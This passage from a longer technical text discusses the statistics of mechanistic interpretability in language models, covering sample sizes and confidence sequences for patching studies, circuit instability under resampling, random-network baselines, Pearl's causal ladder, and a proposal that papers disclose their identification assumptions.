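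The benchmark supplied the correct map between each system and its explanation, so it did not test the hardest part of the problem. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass. The map that swaps (1, 0) with (0, 0.2) is an example. With that map, the second coordinate alone determines the output for all four combinations of 0 and 1, so switching the first coordinate between 0 and 1 does not expose the map. Setting the first coordinate to 0.9 while the second is 0 exposes it, because the output becomes 1. A map that rearranged whole regions of the hidden space, instead of two points, would pass that test too.

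## From tested prompts to a general claim

A patching experiment on one prompt has no sampling error, because the network is deterministic and running it again gives the same result. But a claim about "the model" covers far more prompts and patches than anyone can run, so researchers test a sample and generalise from it, which introduces uncertainty.

### The quantity behind a general claim

Asiaee writes the estimand of such a study as

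θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π.

D is a distribution of inputs, Π is a distribution of interventions, and Y is a score between 0 and 1 for one run. Y is exact for each input and intervention, but its average, θ, depends on how often each combination occurs, which the researcher chooses.

The claim that H2 alone carries the coin's value to the output of the two-copy network fails its interchange test only when the base is heads and the source is tails. The table shows how the accuracy changes with D and Π while the network and the claim stay the same.

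| Coin | How the source is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | Independently of the base | 75% |
| Heads 90% of the time | Independently of the base | 91% |
| Fair | Always the opposite of the base | 50% |

In the second row, the failing combination has a probability of only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. An accuracy score is therefore hard to interpret unless the study states both distributions. The study also needs to state its choice of corrupted prompts, since that choice reordered the heads of the IOI circuit.

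### How many runs are enough

If the runs are independent draws from D and Π, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that works for any score between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample average is within ε of θ if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For 95 per cent confidence and a half-width of 0.05, the formula gives ln 40 / 0.005, or 738 runs. A half-width of 0.01 requires 18,445 runs. The required number of runs does not depend on the size of the network or the number of possible prompts.

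Searching for the best component takes more runs, because the highest of many estimates is likely to be too high. A simple correction divides δ by the number of candidates. Keeping the half-width at 0.05 for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small then requires 1,732 runs per head.

The formula also assumes that the researcher fixes n in advance. Someone who checks the result after every batch and stops when it looks good has many chances to be misled by a lucky streak. Asiaee's solution is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain θ at once with probability at least 1 − δ. One way to build it is to allow an error probability of δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) at run n. These probabilities add up to δ, so the researcher can stop at any time. The intervals are wider, however, so a half-width of 0.05 now takes 4,172 runs.

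A second construction needs far fewer runs when the scores vary little. It tests each candidate value m for the average with a series of bets. The bettor starts with one unit of money, and after each run with score Y the money is multiplied by 1 + λ(Y − m), where λ is a stake chosen beforehand. If m is the true average, each bet is fair, and the probability that the money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. At 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05, so the researcher can reject any m for which the money reaches 20.

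Suppose every run scores 1, and we want to reject an average of 0.95. With a stake of ½, the money grows by 2.5 per cent per run and passes 20 after 122 runs. Asiaee's version, which adjusts the stake as results come in, needed 125 runs.

To test the guarantee, Asiaee simulated 500 evaluations, checking the interval every ten runs and stopping each evaluation as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The 95 per cent betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6 per cent of the evaluations, and the Hoeffding intervals contained it in all of them.

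### The same explanation under mild and severe tests

Asiaee applied these methods to a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The explanations were simplified networks that reduced the second hidden layer from 512 units to 256. Each test replaced every remaining unit's activation, with probability p, with its value on another image, then checked whether the original and simplified networks chose the same digit under matching replacements.

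| Simplified network | Agreement at p = 0.1 | Agreement at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the units whose activations vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merges units using learned maps | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keeps random units | 0.954 | 0.521 |

At p = 0.1, the betting method needed 64 runs to establish that the first network's agreement was at least 0.90, while the Hoeffding method needed 1,141. At p = 0.5, none of the simplified networks reached 0.90. A claim that "the simplified network is 99 per cent faithful" therefore applies only to mild replacements. The more severe test at p = 0.5 isn't necessarily better, because mixing half the activations from two images probably creates states that no image produces.

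Agreement also depends on the score used. In a separate comparison at p = 0.5, Asiaee measured agreement of 0.674 by comparing the chosen digits and 0.578 by comparing the output probabilities. The intervals for the two scores did not overlap at p = 0.5, but they did at p = 0.2 and below.

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Asiaee restored sets of 3 to 13 heads in the corrupted run to their clean-run values. Average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972 for every set. The betting method established a recovery of at least 0.95 after 357 runs for 13 heads and 840 runs for three name movers. These results estimate the denoising effect precisely, but they don't show that the other heads don't contribute to the task, because denoising misses the heads that determine where the name movers attend.

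Sampling suspected failures more often did not reduce the number of runs needed. In five repetitions, showing that a poor explanation scored below 0.70 took a median of 88 runs with ordinary random sampling and 118 with an adaptive sampler, which learned from earlier failures. Showing that a better explanation scored at least 0.90 took medians of 1,217 and 3,800 runs, respectively. Adaptive sampling may still be useful for collecting examples of failure, and the reweighting keeps it from biasing the average.

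### Circuits that change with the sample

A circuit is harder to estimate than an average, because a small change in the scores can change which components the circuit includes. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured the exact effect of noising each edge of GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean.

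That spread alone should not make circuits unstable. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the mean is about 1.6 per cent. But most studies of large models estimate the effects from gradients instead of running every patch. With edge attribution patching, a common gradient-based method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The search then keeps the edges with the highest scores, so an edge just inside the cut-off in one sample can fall outside it in another.

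To test how much a circuit depends on the prompts used to find it, Méloux and colleagues repeatedly drew prompts from the same dataset with replacement and searched for a circuit each time. They measured the overlap between circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.561. Two circuits of 100 edges each with that overlap share about 72 edges.

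Changing the search settings could have a larger effect. On the greater-than task in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, six of seven settings produced circuits with an error rate of 19 or 20 per cent. Their overlap with the most typical circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1, so similar error rates did not mean that two searches had found the same edges.

Méloux and colleagues suggest an average overlap of 0.8 across at least 100 resamples as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. They distinguish instability, which more data or a better method may fix, from non-uniqueness, which remains even with unlimited data, as in the small XOR networks they had studied earlier. A circuit can meet the 0.8 threshold without being unique, because a search that always picks the same one of two equivalent circuits is perfectly stable.

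Part of the instability comes from the estimator. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a flaw in a widely used gradient method, which multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient along a path between two prompts. Suppose the input moves from x = 0 to x = 1 and the score is a² + 0.9b, where a = x² and b = x. Freezing a at its starting value lowers the final score by 1, and freezing b lowers it by 0.9. The usual method scores a at ⅔ and b at 0.9, which reverses their order. Wu and colleagues instead weight the gradient at each step by how far the activation moves in that step, which gives the correct scores of 1 and 0.9. On four models and three tasks, their circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as the older method's.

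A better estimator can't remove differences between prompts. Wu and colleagues found that sentence templates for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small fell into two groups. Circuits for individual prompts overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. An average over both groups could therefore describe a circuit that the model doesn't use on any single prompt.

This seems to conflict with the results of Méloux and colleagues, whose circuits had an average overlap of 0.799 after paraphrasing. But they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts, and they did not paraphrase the agreement task. Wu and colleagues conclude that no study can cover every template, so it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task. For now, their evidence supports the narrower practice of naming the templates that a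 circuit covers.

Large variation between prompts can also be an artefact of the score. Circuit faithfulness is often calculated as the change in the circuit's output divided by the change in the full model's output. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.05, the score is 5, even though the two changes differ by only 0.04. Wu and colleagues attribute the most extreme scores to prompts on which the full model's output barely changes.

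*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, a forum post, recommends reporting the variance across prompts along with the mean. It warns against removing prompts until the variance looks small, because this resembles searching for a favourable result.

### Findings in random networks

A precise, repeatable result may have nothing to do with what the network learned. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparently significant brain activity, because they had deliberately left out the correction for testing many locations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from running 300 film reviews through an untrained BERT, a language model whose weights were random. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated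 with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

This result is less strange than the salmon result. A network with random weights still produces different activations for different words, so a probe can learn which activations go with words like "terrible". The activations contain that information, but the network hasn't been trained to use it.

Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. Suppose the trained network scores higher than each of 99 random copies. If training made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 100. When applied to probes, their version of the test removed some false discoveries and greatly reduced the apparent size of others.

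They call this "a very low bar", since an explanation can beat random networks and still be wrong. The test also checks something different from patching. A patch that changes the output of a random network has a real effect on that network, but it would be a mistake to conclude that training created a mechanism there. Méloux and colleagues make a similar distinction for trained networks, where the effect of a specified patch has one definite value, but the question of where a mechanism is located may not have a unique answer.

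### What observations, interventions and counterfactuals support

Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's ladder of causation to match claims to evidence. The table gives their main examples.

| Evidence | Supports | Does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: a probe predicts sentiment from layer 12 | Sentiment can be decoded from layer 12 | The model computes sentiment there |
| Intervention: patching head 9.6 changes IOI answers | The head affects answers under the tested conditions | The head is the IOI mechanism |
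| Counterfactual: with one layer's activation from another prompt, this run would have given a different answer | The change would have altered this run | The layer encodes the relevant concept in general |

Joshi and colleagues hold that most patching studies reach only the second row. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have output if layer 5 had taken its value from a prompt about the Colosseum. Pearl's method for answering this has three steps. Abduction infers the outside factors behind the observed run, action makes the change, and prediction recomputes the outcome with those factors held fixed. In their view, patching performs the action step but lacks the structural model needed for abduction and prediction.

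For a person, abduction is the hard part, because many of the outside factors go unrecorded.

In a fixed network, the weights are the structural model, and the outside factors are the prompt and the arithmetic path. A researcher can hold both factors fixed, and can therefore complete all three steps and answer the Eiffel Tower question by rerunning the same prompt with the patch.

Abduction becomes a real problem when records are missing. If a chatbot sampled a harmful answer and nobody kept the random numbers, rerunning it with a patch gives the probabilities of other answers, but not the answer the patched model would have given on that occasion.

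Joshi and colleagues are right that a successful patch does not show that a component is necessary or unique. They say a claim of necessity must specify what stays fixed. For example, on a heads run of the two-copy network, H1 is unnecessary if H2 keeps its value of 1 but necessary if the experimenter holds H2 at 0. The experimenter can test both claims by rerunning the network. Showing that no other component could do the same job requires a search over alternatives, however many counterfactuals the researcher has tested.

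Joshi and colleagues also classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They found that 53.5 per cent (95 per cent interval roughly 44 to 63) were worded in a way that could suggest more than the method supported. A language model made the main classifications, and agreement among seven models was moderate. When the researchers stopped counting conventional phrases such as "the circuit", the share fell to 47 per cent.

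Most of these gaps were one step, typically a patching result that the paper described with a verb such as "encodes". The ladder does not explain this gap well. Patching one prompt already gives counterfactual evidence, and more of it would not establish what an activation encodes, because "encodes" makes a claim about meaning or uniqueness. The larger gaps, where papers used such language for results from probes alone, do fit the ladder and made up 12.4 per cent of claims.

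### Should papers list their assumptions?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes a rule borrowed from econometrics. Researchers who make a causal claim should say so in the abstract and name their identification strategy. They should also list their assumptions in a numbered section, test or stress them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

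The paper supports its proposal with an audit of ten papers, none of which had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions informally. Five treated a score such as circuit faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim required, and three did so in part.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person classified them, so the counts do not estimate how common the practice is. A second audit found no section on assumptions in 30 papers, but this adds little because its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which could hardly reveal whether the main text has one. The coders' agreement was also low on some questions. It was 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed assumptions and 0.43 for whether it substituted a score for them, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Either 19 or 26 papers made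 the substitution, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements.

The audit can also miss disclosures reported as test results. Lin and Liu fault the IOI study for not stating the assumption that its circuit was complete, but Wang and colleagues tested completeness and reported that the circuit failed the test. That result is more informative than a stated assumption.

The case for the proposal therefore depends on the assumptions. An experimenter can measure the effect of a given patch on a given prompt by running it, which requires almost none of them. The assumptions matter when a paper interprets the effect, and reruns can test some of them better than others.

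| Assumption | Claim that needs it | What reruns can show |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit is complete | "These components do the whole task" | Whether chosen sets of other components matter, but there are too many sets to test them all |
| The patch does not open another route | "The patch worked through the normal mechanism" | Some dormant pathways, but not all |
| The score captures the behaviour | "This component controls honesty" | Whether other scores give the same result |
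| The autoencoder's features are the model's own units | "The model computes with this feature" | The feature's effect, but not whether another set of features would do as well |
| The search found a real alignment | "The network implements this algorithm" | Whether the alignment works on new inputs and fails on random networks |
| Ablation removed the whole concept | "The model does not use this concept" | Whether the concept can still be decoded and still affects the output |

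The assumption about an autoencoder's features shows why disclosure could help. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. This result is a problem for a paper that calls its features the basic units of the model's computation, but not for one that only reports the effect of changing a feature. Stating the assumption would show readers which kind of claim a paper makes.

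In a simple patching study, the "identification strategy" is always that the researchers ran the patch, so naming it tells readers less than reporting the distributions of prompts and patches, the score and the uncertainty, all of which are on Asiaee's reporting checklist. Lin and Liu acknowledge that lists of assumptions could become boilerplate. The best protection is their requirement that researchers say what result would count against each assumption, because readers can easily look for that result when anyone can rerun the network.
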